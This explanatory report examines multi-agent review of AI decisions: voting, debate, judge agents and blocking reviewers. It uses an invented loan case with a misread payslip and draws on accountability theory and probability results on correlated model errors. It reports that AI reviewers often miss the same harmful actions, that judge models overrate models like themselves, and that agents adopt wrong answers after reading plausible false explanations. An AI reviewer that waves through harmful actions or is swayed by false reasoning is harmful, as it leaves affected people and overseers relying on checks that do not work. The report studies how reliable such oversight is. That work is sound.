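# Multi-agent review of AI decisions: does it catch errors, and does it improve accountability?

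## How AI components review each other, and what accountability asks of them

In multi-agent review, several AI components vote on, debate or check a decision before it takes effect. The components are usually agents, which are large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) given a role, instructions and often tools such as a document search or a payment function. One hope is that a second look will catch mistakes. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that designers in medicine, software and security add debate between agents mainly to reduce errors and improve trustworthiness. The other hope is that a decision will be easier to answer for if several parties have examined it.

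These designs draw on both machine learning and human approval procedures. Machine learning has long used ensembles, groups of models whose outputs a program averages or counts, because separate models tend to make partly different mistakes. Debate among language models is more recent. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) added a judge to manage the exchange. The four-eyes principle, the rule in banks and elsewhere that two people must approve a transaction, is much older than either method. Like an ensemble, it is meant to reduce errors, but it also leaves two employees an auditor can ask why they signed. If a bank replaces the second signatory with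 a second model, the transaction still gets a second check, but the auditor may no longer have a second person to question.

### A loan application with one wrong number

Lending is a realistic setting in which to examine these designs. Deutsche Bank's technology chief told Reuters in October 2026 that AI had cut some lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes, according to CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the Singapore bank DBS is giving about 1,500 managers agents that draft credit memos for them to refine.

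In a simpler, invented case, a woman asks to borrow €60,000 from her bank over four years, with repayments of €1,400 a month. The bank's policy forbids repayments above 35 per cent of monthly income. Her payslip shows €3,200 a month, so the repayments would take about 44 per cent of her income and the bank should refuse. But the software that reads the scanned payslip has entered €5,200 in the application file, which lowers the share to 27 per cent. Three agents handle the file. An income agent assesses what she earns, a policy agent compares the application with the lending rules, and a review agent examines the proposed decision. The scan stays attached to the file, and an agent can open it if its instructions and tools allow. Unlike at DBS, no employee looks at the case before the bank pays out.

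*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a real system much like the policy agent, a prototype at the Austrian Erste Bank. A language model turns 50 pages of lending principles into 36 rules and checks each application against each rule. For each rule it returns one of five verdicts, from "compliant" to "manual review required", with a justification drawn from the application. On 11 real applications with 13 known policy exceptions, it flagged 11 of the 13. It also found some problems that employees had overlooked and raised false alarms, which were not fully counted. Voboril treats it as an aid to human reviewers. Because the model receives only a rule and an application, a checker of this kind can establish that 27 per cent satisfies a 35 per cent limit, but not that the stated income of €5,200 is false.

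### Four ways to review the application

In a majority vote, each agent receives the whole file and gives a complete verdict without seeing the others'. The most common verdict wins, so the outcome is decided by a counting rule that people chose before the application came in. If all three agents work from the file, they approve the loan unanimously, but their agreement means little because all three votes rest on one line of data. If the income agent happens to open the scan and finds €3,200, it votes to refuse but loses two to one, since it had no way to tell the others. The process leaves a list of verdicts and a count, along with reasons if the bank's software requires them. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, points out that when agents answer independently like this, there is no record of why their answers differed.

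The details of a voting rule can decide a case. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for multi-agent experiments, offers simple votes, approval votes, rankings and a method in which each agent distributes up to 25 points among the candidate answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a set-up in which agents discuss a problem and then vote, and the first agent's solution stands if they reach no decision within the allowed rounds. If agents split on a loan application, such a default would decide whether the applicant gets the loan, and an engineer would have chosen it months earlier in a configuration file.

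Debate can spread a correct answer from one agent to another. In Du and colleagues' procedure, each agent first answers alone. A program then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's instructions and asks for an updated response, repeating this for a set number of rounds. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. In their worked example, an arithmetic problem about gems in a chest, one agent answers 225 and the other correctly answers 595. After reading the other solution, the mistaken agent changes its answer to 560 and, a round later, to 595.

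In the loan example, the income agent can tell the other two that the payslip reads €3,200, and they can open the scan and change their verdicts. But the income agent may also wrongly give way, since the other two are both working from a figure of €5,200 and Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable". Whether discussion works better than a plain vote seems to depend on the model. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, agreement by discussion generally suited larger models and voting suited smaller ones. The agents decide as a group, or by a vote at the end if they still differ, and the procedure leaves a transcript of all their messages. If the income agent gave way, the transcript includes that exchange, but no step of the procedure marks it or requires the other agents to answer the objection.

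In some designs, a judge makes the final decision instead of the group. The income agent and the policy agent each write an opinion, and the review agent reads both and rules. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38.4 per cent of the 151 debate designs they counted. In *MALLM*, a judge may pick one of the submitted solutions or write a new one, such as a smaller loan that no other agent proposed. The judge sees the opinions and may or may not see the documents behind them. If it sees only the opinions, it may treat the €5,200 in one as confirmation of the same figure in the other, although both agents copied the number from the same file. To address this problem, *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how financial firms vet merchants, proposes a field that records whether apparently different results come from the same upstream record or the same submission by the applicant. Using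 a judge leaves the most readable record of the designs discussed so far, with two opinions and a ruling. It also concentrates the decision in one model, and *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* warns that a model may not judge fairly when the agents before it run on different models.

A reviewer with the power to block decides whether a proposed action goes ahead, rather than choosing among answers. The income and policy agents prepare the approval, and the review agent either allows the €60,000 payment or stops it, but cannot grant the woman a loan itself. Whether it catches an error depends on what it is allowed to examine. If it sees only the proposal and a summary, it passes the €5,200 figure along with the rest. If it is told to open the source document behind every figure, it can find the mismatch and block the payment. Agents that check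 facts in this way are uncommon in the research on debate. Motger and colleagues found a verifier, an agent that checks the correctness of statements or intermediate results, in 6.0 per cent of designs.

A blocking reviewer's record contains the proposal, the verdict and perhaps a reason. A block needs a reason so that someone can fix the problem, but a system may store only the word "approved" for a pass, even though the passed cases are the ones that later produce losses. *Distance from the Truth* similarly criticizes the single label "verified", which can merge several findings (the document is authentic, it belongs to this applicant, the risk conditions hold) and keep an underwriter from seeing what remains open.

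### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes a loose sense of accountability, close to "good conduct", from a strict one. He calls the loose sense a virtue and the strict sense a mechanism. An outsider can check only for the mechanism. Its standard definition comes from his earlier article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

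Under this definition, the actor must give the explanation to a specific forum, such as a court, an audit office or a superior, so a press release to the public does not count. The actor must also feel obliged to give it. Finally, the actor must face possible consequences, from fines to a ruined reputation, even if none follow. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is merely supplying information. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations still qualifies as a forum if another body can act on them. In the loan case, the forum could be the bank's auditors, the banking supervisor or a court. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) would add the customer, because people harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always gain standing to demand explanations.

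The review agent could arguably be the forum itself. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences, and a reviewer that questions the income agent and then blocks the payment does ask, judge and impose a consequence. One objection is that accountability in his sense looks back on conduct, while a check before the payment is a form of control, a wider category that includes orders and rules which nobody has to justify to anyone. The weightier objection is that the income agent has nothing a sanction could take away. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether a forum can request information from an agent, discuss it and impose a sanction, and concludes that too much of today's AI fails on all of these counts. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that nobody can sue or punish an AI system, so accountability cannot be established where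 no suitable person or organisation is available.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) is more hopeful and sets out a research agenda for agents that give accounts to one another and demand them. That might well improve how such a system works internally. But a borrower with a loan she cannot repay needs someone who can change its terms or pay compensation, and for now that is the bank or the people in it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) likewise lists the possible actors as natural persons, groups and organisations. Dividing the blame among many contributors is harder, though Bovens allows a forum to treat the organisation as a single actor.

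Accountability differs from transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition. Open records give a forum material to examine, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to scrutinise them or to reply. The bank could hand over forty pages of agent messages without anyone having to explain them. Legal liability overlaps with accountability but is not identical to it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* treats liability as one part of accountability, and courts are one of Bovens's forums, with the most detailed standards. Yet a bank can settle a claim without ever explaining itself, and an ombudsman can obtain an explanation and a correction without any court.

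### Correct without an account, wrong with one

A decision can be accurate, in that it fits the facts and the policy, and the bank may still be unable to account for it. Suppose the judge rightly refuses the loan because the income agent opened the scan. The applicant asks why, and the bank checks its logs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar mortgage case in which four agents write to four separate databases. The investigator finds a credit score of 738 in one of them, with advice to proceed to income verification, but cannot tell from that entry whether the verification took place. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that such logs record what happened, while a forum wants to know why the action was authorised, and that the reasons were often in prompts and working memory that the system discarded when the task ended. According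 to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), each step can carry a valid identity while the chain back to the task that a human authorised is lost. The bank also can't rely on running the application again, because randomness in the models' output makes results hard to repeat, as Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) note in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*.

Suppose a loan officer must approve the payment under her own name. She relies on the €5,200 figure and signs. Six months later the borrower falls behind. The file holds the scan, the extracted figure, the policy agent's verdict and the officer's note that she did not open the payslip. The supervisor questions the bank, hears its explanation, finds the check inadequate and orders the bank to compare every extracted figure with its source. The borrower gets new terms and the officer gets a warning. This process meets every element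 of Bovens's definition of accountability, even though the decision was wrong. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), written by lawyers who advise lenders, also emphasizes human responsibility. It describes the credit file as evidence that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, which is the one thing AI cannot supply.

Prakash tested a structured form of deliberation (any exchange in which agents respond to each other's proposals before a decision is fixed) among four agents. Each session ends with a "decision packet" that records the chosen option, the unresolved objections, the conditions for reopening the matter and a minority report, which is the objection of an overruled agent. Over 45 tasks, 98 per cent of the structured sessions produced a minority report, while a single agent, a vote, repeated sampling from one model and free debate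 never did. Yet the single agent scored 8.84 out of 10 for overall quality, against 8.24 for the structured sessions, which processed about 62 times as much text as the single agent. A language model did the scoring, and many of the tasks had no single right answer, so the scores are only a rough measure of accuracy. And since the procedure requires a packet, producing one shows little more than that the software followed the procedure. No auditor or customer tried to use a packet to hold anyone to account.

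### What would count as a yes

The evidence therefore has to answer two questions, and a yes to one settles nothing about the other.

Showing that the review catches errors requires cases whose right answers are known independently, such as a thousand applications with confirmed incomes. On those cases, the review must lower the miss rate (the share of wrong or harmful decisions that get through) without raising the false alarm rate (the share of acceptable decisions that it blocks or flags) so high that the bank would switch it off. It should be compared with a single agent that has the same documents and a similar computing budget. Otherwise, its advantage may come from the extra computation, or from one of its agents being able to open the scan.

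Review improves accountability only if it helps make someone answer for the outcome. For a given decision, a forum outside the system must be able to find a person or organisation with a duty to explain it, obtain a record good enough to question that explanation, reach a judgement, and have some consequence follow if the explanation fails. The review has to contribute to this, for example by preserving the income agent's objection and the name of the employee who had the authority to act on it. If the bank would be just as answerable with one agent as with three, the review has not improved accountability. A longer transcript increases only transparency if it is nobody's job to respond to it.

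## Probability theory: when several reviewers catch more errors than one

Whether a second or third agent lowers the error rate depends on how often each agent is right and how often the agents make errors on the same cases. Probability theory can be used to predict the effect from these two quantities, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how often language models make errors on the same cases. This evidence is about catching errors and does not settle who is accountable for the ones that get through.

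### What a majority vote adds

The oldest relevant result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right and that their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another voter is wrong.

Suppose three agents independently decide loan applications, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent, where the 3 counts the agents that could be the one in error. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20 to 10.4 per cent. A majority of five such agents is right 94.2 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 98.0 per cent, and the figure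 approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

If the three agents share one answer in half of the cases, perhaps because they all rely on the same extracted figure, the majority in those cases is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent. In the other half, where the agents are independent, it is still right 89.6 per cent of the time. The average is 84.8 per cent, so half of the gain from voting is lost. Extra agents help only in the independent half, so even a thousand of them could not lift the group above 90 per cent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that if a common factor links the agents' errors, the majority's error rate has a floor above zero however many agents vote. For agents that are right 80 per cent of the time, with a common factor behind half of the variation, the formula gives a floor of about 12 per cent.

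The theorem also implies that a majority vote lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. Three independent agents that are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority in only 35.2 per cent of cases, and each further pair of agents lowers that figure. A vote amplifies whichever answer the agents already favour, so a single agent makes fewer errors if they usually favour the wrong one. The threshold of one half applies to votes between two options. For votes with more options, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that the right answer only has to be more likely than any one wrong answer. For example, if agents pick the right loan size out of four 40 per cent of the time, a large vote can still improve accuracy if their errors are spread evenly over the other three.

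A good average can hide cases in which agents are usually wrong. Suppose four in five applications are easy and each agent gets 95 per cent of them right, while the fifth contains something misleading and each agent gets only 20 per cent of such applications right. Each agent's average is still 80 per cent. Even if three agents err independently on every application, their majority vote is right on 99.3 per cent of the easy ones and 10.4 per cent of the hard ones, or 81.5 per cent overall. Voting removes most of the occasional errors on easy applications but makes errors on hard ones more likely.

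*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates made by small models. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, the study found almost no correlation between the remaining errors (from −0.010 to 0.032). Repeated answers were independent in that narrow sense, but they shared the average error on each question, which averaging more answers does not reduce.

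### One reviewer with a veto, then two

A single accuracy figure is nearly useless for judging a reviewer that can block actions, because harmful actions are usually rare. If 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, a reviewer with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent will stop 9 of them, but it will also block about 100 harmless actions. Only about one in twelve blocked actions is harmful. This reviewer decides 99.0 per cent of cases correctly, while one that approved everything would be right in 99.9 per cent of cases and stop no harmful actions.

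A second reviewer with the same error rates and its own veto can stop harmful actions that the first one missed. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent of harmful actions. But if the second reviewer misses 60 per cent of what the first one missed, 6 per cent get through, six times as many. The second reviewer also adds false alarms, though fewer when the two reviewers share them. Where the reviewers' mistakes overlap, the table assumes an overlap of 60 per cent for both misses and false alarms. It also includes a design that stops an action only if both reviewers object.

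| Design | Harmful actions let through (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.0 | 100 |
| Two, either can block, independent errors | 0.1 | 199 |
| Two, either can block, 60% overlap | 0.6 | 140 |
| Two, both must object, independent errors | 1.9 | 1 |
| Two, both must object, 60% overlap | 1.4 | 60 |

Requiring both reviewers to object before an action is blocked nearly eliminates false alarms when their errors are independent, but it lets more harm through than one reviewer working alone. If either reviewer can block an action alone, the first blocks about 11 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops. The second blocks 100 or more additional harmless actions for each additional harmful one, whether or not the reviewers' errors overlap. Blocking that many harmless actions may be justified to stop a fraudulent €60,000 payment, but not to catch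 a typing error in a letter. The same calculation applies if the second reviewer is a person, since people and software can overlook the same things.

### Why discussion need not improve the average

So far, the agents have not communicated. Choi, Zhu and Li's main theorem gives conditions under which discussion does no better on average than independent checks, even though an agent that has made a mistake can learn of it from the others.

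In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, showing how strongly it leans towards that answer. (Formally, the tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities.) An agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer, and gives that answer 60 per cent of the time. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's tally.

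Suppose this agent reads the answer of one peer, who is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the tallies become 4 and 2, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 0.667. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5. The expected belief after the exchange is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. Probability theorists call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

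The result holds only if the peer is exactly as reliable as the agent. The expected belief rises to 0.633 with a peer who is right 80 per cent of the time, and falls to 0.567 with one who is right 40 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues show that the expected belief stays level in every round if the agents are identical and all read one another, because they all add the same answers to the same tallies. It can change if each agent sees only its neighbours in a line or a ring. If the agents differ, individual beliefs can drift, but the group's pooled belief stays level if all the agents read one another and their tallies have equal totals, because the weaker agents then gain what the stronger ones lose.

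Exchanging answers can make a majority vote slightly less accurate even when the agents' average belief stays the same. Three agents with tallies of 3 and 2 reach a correct majority 64.8 per cent of the time. If each agent then reads all three answers, including its own, they all come to hold the same belief, which can be as low as 0.375 or as high as 0.75 but still averages 0.6. When they vote again, the majority is right 64.2 per cent of the time. This small loss has the same cause as the loss in the jury example. The second votes all depend on the same chance results from the first round, so the agents' errors are no longer independent.

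In benchmark tests by Choi and colleagues, voting without debate accounted for most of the gains. As a check on the theorem, they also tracked the mean accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, over five rounds of debate on seven sets of questions. They describe the curves as essentially flat. That is fair for four of the seven sets, such as professional medicine, where accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. But accuracy fell from 77 to 73 per cent on school mathematics, from 54 to 49 on arithmetic and from 49 to 40 on formal logic. The fall on formal logic is worse than the theorem predicts, and the agents seem to have found wrong answers more persuasive than right ones there.

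### Do agents count answers or weigh reasons?

In the model, a peer's message counts only as one more vote for an answer. Actual agents also read the peer's argument, and an agent that could recognise a sound argument should move towards the truth more often than away from it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves this within the same framework, showing that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to peers with higher confidence scores and those scores rise with correctness. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the messages that sway agents are more often the correct ones, which is an empirical question.

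Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on about a thousand of them. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions, seeing either nothing from the other copies, their answers alone, or their answers and reasoning.

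Asking the agents again changed 37 per cent of the answers, and an observer of an ordinary debate would have attributed those changes to persuasion. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3 per cent switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw only the peers' answers, so those answers influence agents even without reasoning. Another 487 answers switched only after the agent had also seen the reasoning, so the assumption that reasons have no effect is false. Of those 487 switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

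On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.2 per cent of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9 per cent after reading one another's reasoning, a rise that the theorem does not predict. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35 per cent of the time in both conditions, because reading the reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Sharing reasoning also took 57 per cent more text.

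In a further test, Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers themselves. With four peers, an agent's accuracy was 5.6 per cent when none of them was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. This is close to what a vote among the peers would produce. In the loan example, an income agent that has opened the payslip is like the single correct peer, and if loan files resemble exam questions, it will usually fail to persuade the others. Bad arguments can also persuade agents. On questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when a peer only stated it and 87.0 per cent when the peer gave a plausible false explanation. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, were harder to mislead, but false explanations also made them more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

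In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much a peer's final line and the reasoning before it each influence an agent, using smaller open models. They showed the agent either the final line alone or the message without it, and recorded how far the agent's preference shifted. The reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the combined effect on Qwen3.5-9B and 60 per cent on Gemma-4-E4B. In all three models they tested, a peer with a strong stated track record had more influence than one with a poor record. This kind of weighting could make debate work if someone has measured the track record and not just written it into the prompt.

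Two theoretical objections to the unchanged-belief theorem are narrower than they first appear. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a more hopeful one by Hu and colleagues. If at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, expected correctness in the next round is strictly higher than if no agent had done so. Both theorems can be true, because the second compares debates that start with such a response to debates that don't, and does not show that debate beats a vote on average. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the unchanged-belief theorem requires a fixed list of answers and updating by counts, neither of which describes open-ended writing. But a choice between approval and refusal does have a fixed list. If the agents are drafting terms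 for a smaller loan, the theorem leaves open whether discussion improves the draft.

The counting assumption therefore doesn't describe these models correctly. The practical conclusion still roughly holds for copies of one model answering exam questions, because reasons misled the copies about as often as they corrected them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical reasoning, likewise found that sound arguments drove the correct changes but that debates rarely overturned a wrong majority. Debate probably has the best chance of helping when agents can check the reasons their peers offer. For example, they can check the claim "The payslip reads €3,200" if they can open the scan.

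### How often models make the same mistakes

Long before language models existed, engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail on different inputs, and a vote among them would hide each one's faults. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a well-known test of this idea, using 27 versions that students at two universities had written to one specification. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

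Combining programs written by AI agents also reduces failures, but the programs share some of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one study in which a vote among three agent-written versions cut the mean number of failures from roughly 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining different models brought less than half the reliability gain expected if they failed independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often language models make the same errors. It covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on HELM and 42 per cent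 on Hugging Face. Random guesses among the wrong options would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively. Errors also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates how alike the models are, because exam writers include tempting wrong options that would attract even quite different test-takers. A vote still fails if the models choose the same wrong answer, whatever the reason. A more serious limit is that the measure shows how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. If the only options are approval and refusal, two agents that are both wrong always agree, so the figure would be 100 per cent for any pair.

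Goel and colleagues built a related measure for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, it adjusts for each model's accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Both groups found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so adding the best available models to a panel may improve safety less than hoped.

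Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether models are wrong on the same items, which is what matters for a vote. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 would mean the errors were independent and 1 would mean the models always erred together.

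Under a formula from survey statistics, a panel of k judges whose errors correlate at r counts as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges. For the three loan agents that share an answer half of the time, r is 0.5 and the result is 1.5. For Kohli's nine judges it is 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. Their majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A bank that cited a unanimous panel as proof of careful checking would be greatly overstating the evidence.

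Ambiguity explains little of the shortfall. People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But when Kohli looked only at the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.67 judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it counted as 1.99.

Panels do no better on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting does not identify which one.

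If the agents talk, the number of independent votes falls further. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the copies first disagreed, the debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies working alone. In a three-round run, debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by about one percentage point in two of the three models. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. Agreement is therefore a weaker sign of a correct answer after debate, and a system that refers split decisions to a person will refer fewer of its mistakes.

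### Whether another developer's model helps

Replacing a copy of a model with a different model helps. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors correlated at 0.906 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Even so, thirty answers from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent answers.

Changing the developer as well as the model helps less than one would hope. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between two from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. These figures come from test questions, not harmful actions, but they indicate the rough scale. The next table applies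 them to two reviewers that can each veto an action alone and that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions.

| Pair of reviewers | Error correlation | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different developers, Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same developer, Kohli | 0.44 | 4.9% |
| Different families, *Hidden Clones* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Same family, *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 7.0% |

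On these figures, a second reviewer is well worth having, and choosing one from a different developer makes a modest difference. Developer is also a poor predictor of which pairs will differ. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer or a base architecture raised agreement on errors by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but more accurate models also agreed more on errors, even when they were unrelated. Kohli's nine models all date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may differ, though the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect that they err more independently.

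*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, more optimistically, that mixed committees keep error correlation low enough for voting to work in practice. How much a committee helps depends largely on what it is compared with. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on the first dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others, but identifying the best member requires an answer key. On the first dataset, the nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. A bank should probably use its best single model if it has tested its models on its own past applications. Otherwise, a mixed panel gives it some protection, and it could get more by measuring which pairs of models miss the same files. Neither approach would catch an error in the applicant's income if every model receives the same figure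 of €5,200 and none sees the payslip.

### Reviewers that resemble the agent they check

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, then compared the marks with the true scores. When the judge and the other model chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and overrated those from its own developer most. Kim and colleagues report that Goel's group similarly found that judges favored the models most like them.

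The opposite error appeared with models more accurate than the judge. Whenever such a model was right and the judge was wrong, the judge marked the right answer as a mistake, and so underestimated the model's accuracy. For a reviewer with a veto, the first pattern raises the miss rate and the second raises the false alarm rate. A bank that uses a cheap model to check a stronger one may have both problems. The experiment's results apply most strongly to reviewers that have only their own answer to rely on. A review agent that compares each figure with its source document can catch an error that it would have made itself.

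## Experiments on questions with known answers: debate, voting and a single model

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, such as exam questions and school mathematics problems, so researchers can count exactly how many errors a debate removes. These experiments provide evidence about catching errors but not about accountability, because nobody in them has to answer for a wrong result. Debate usually beats a single model that answers once, but it seldom beats the same model answering several times with a vote at the end.

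### The gains reported in 2023

Du and colleagues tested their debate procedure on the model then behind ChatGPT. Using three debating agents instead of one raised accuracy from 67.0 to 81.8 per cent on arithmetic, from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent on GSM8K (a standard set of school mathematics problems), and from 66.0 to 73.8 per cent on a test of writing biographies of computer scientists. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

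The experiment included a majority vote among three agents, which scored 69.0 per cent on arithmetic and 81.0 per cent on GSM8K. But each voter answered once, while each debater answered at least twice and read the other agents' solutions in between. A debate took at least twice as much computation as a vote, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from the discussion and how much from the extra computation. On GSM8K, debate's four-point lead over voting was also about as large as the margins of error. Du and colleagues reported no vote for the biographies or the other factual tasks.

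### A vote on the debaters' first answers

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the answers that agents give before any discussion. Every debate also has to produce those answers, so the vote always uses less computation. If the vote still does better, extra computation can't explain the result.

The experiments used five copies of a model and seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, GSM8K, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judgements about chatbot replies. Depending on the debate's layout, each agent read all the other agents' answers, each read only some of them, or a central agent collected the answers and wrote the next version. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 per cent with a single agent, 76.9 per cent with voting and 73.8 per cent with the best debate setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent. Longer debates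 did not help. When all the Qwen agents read one another's answers for five rounds instead of two, their average fell to 70.5 per cent, below that of a single agent.

With Qwen, voting beat debate overall only because of arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the best debate setting 76 per cent. Over the other six sets, the debate averaged 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2 per cent. With Llama, the vote still led by about two points on those six. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that debate does harm than that voting does about as well and costs less.

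Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The vote scored 94.3 per cent on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0 per cent, while both scored 86.7 per cent on a test of everyday reasoning. Choi and colleagues also tried mixed teams, in which copies of the 7B model played roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer. The vote scored higher on GSM8K, by 93.7 to 89.0 per cent, but debate scored higher on professional medicine, by 84.2 to 82.4 per cent. Since all the roles ran on one model, these results are weak evidence about mixing models from different developers.

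### Right answers that turn wrong

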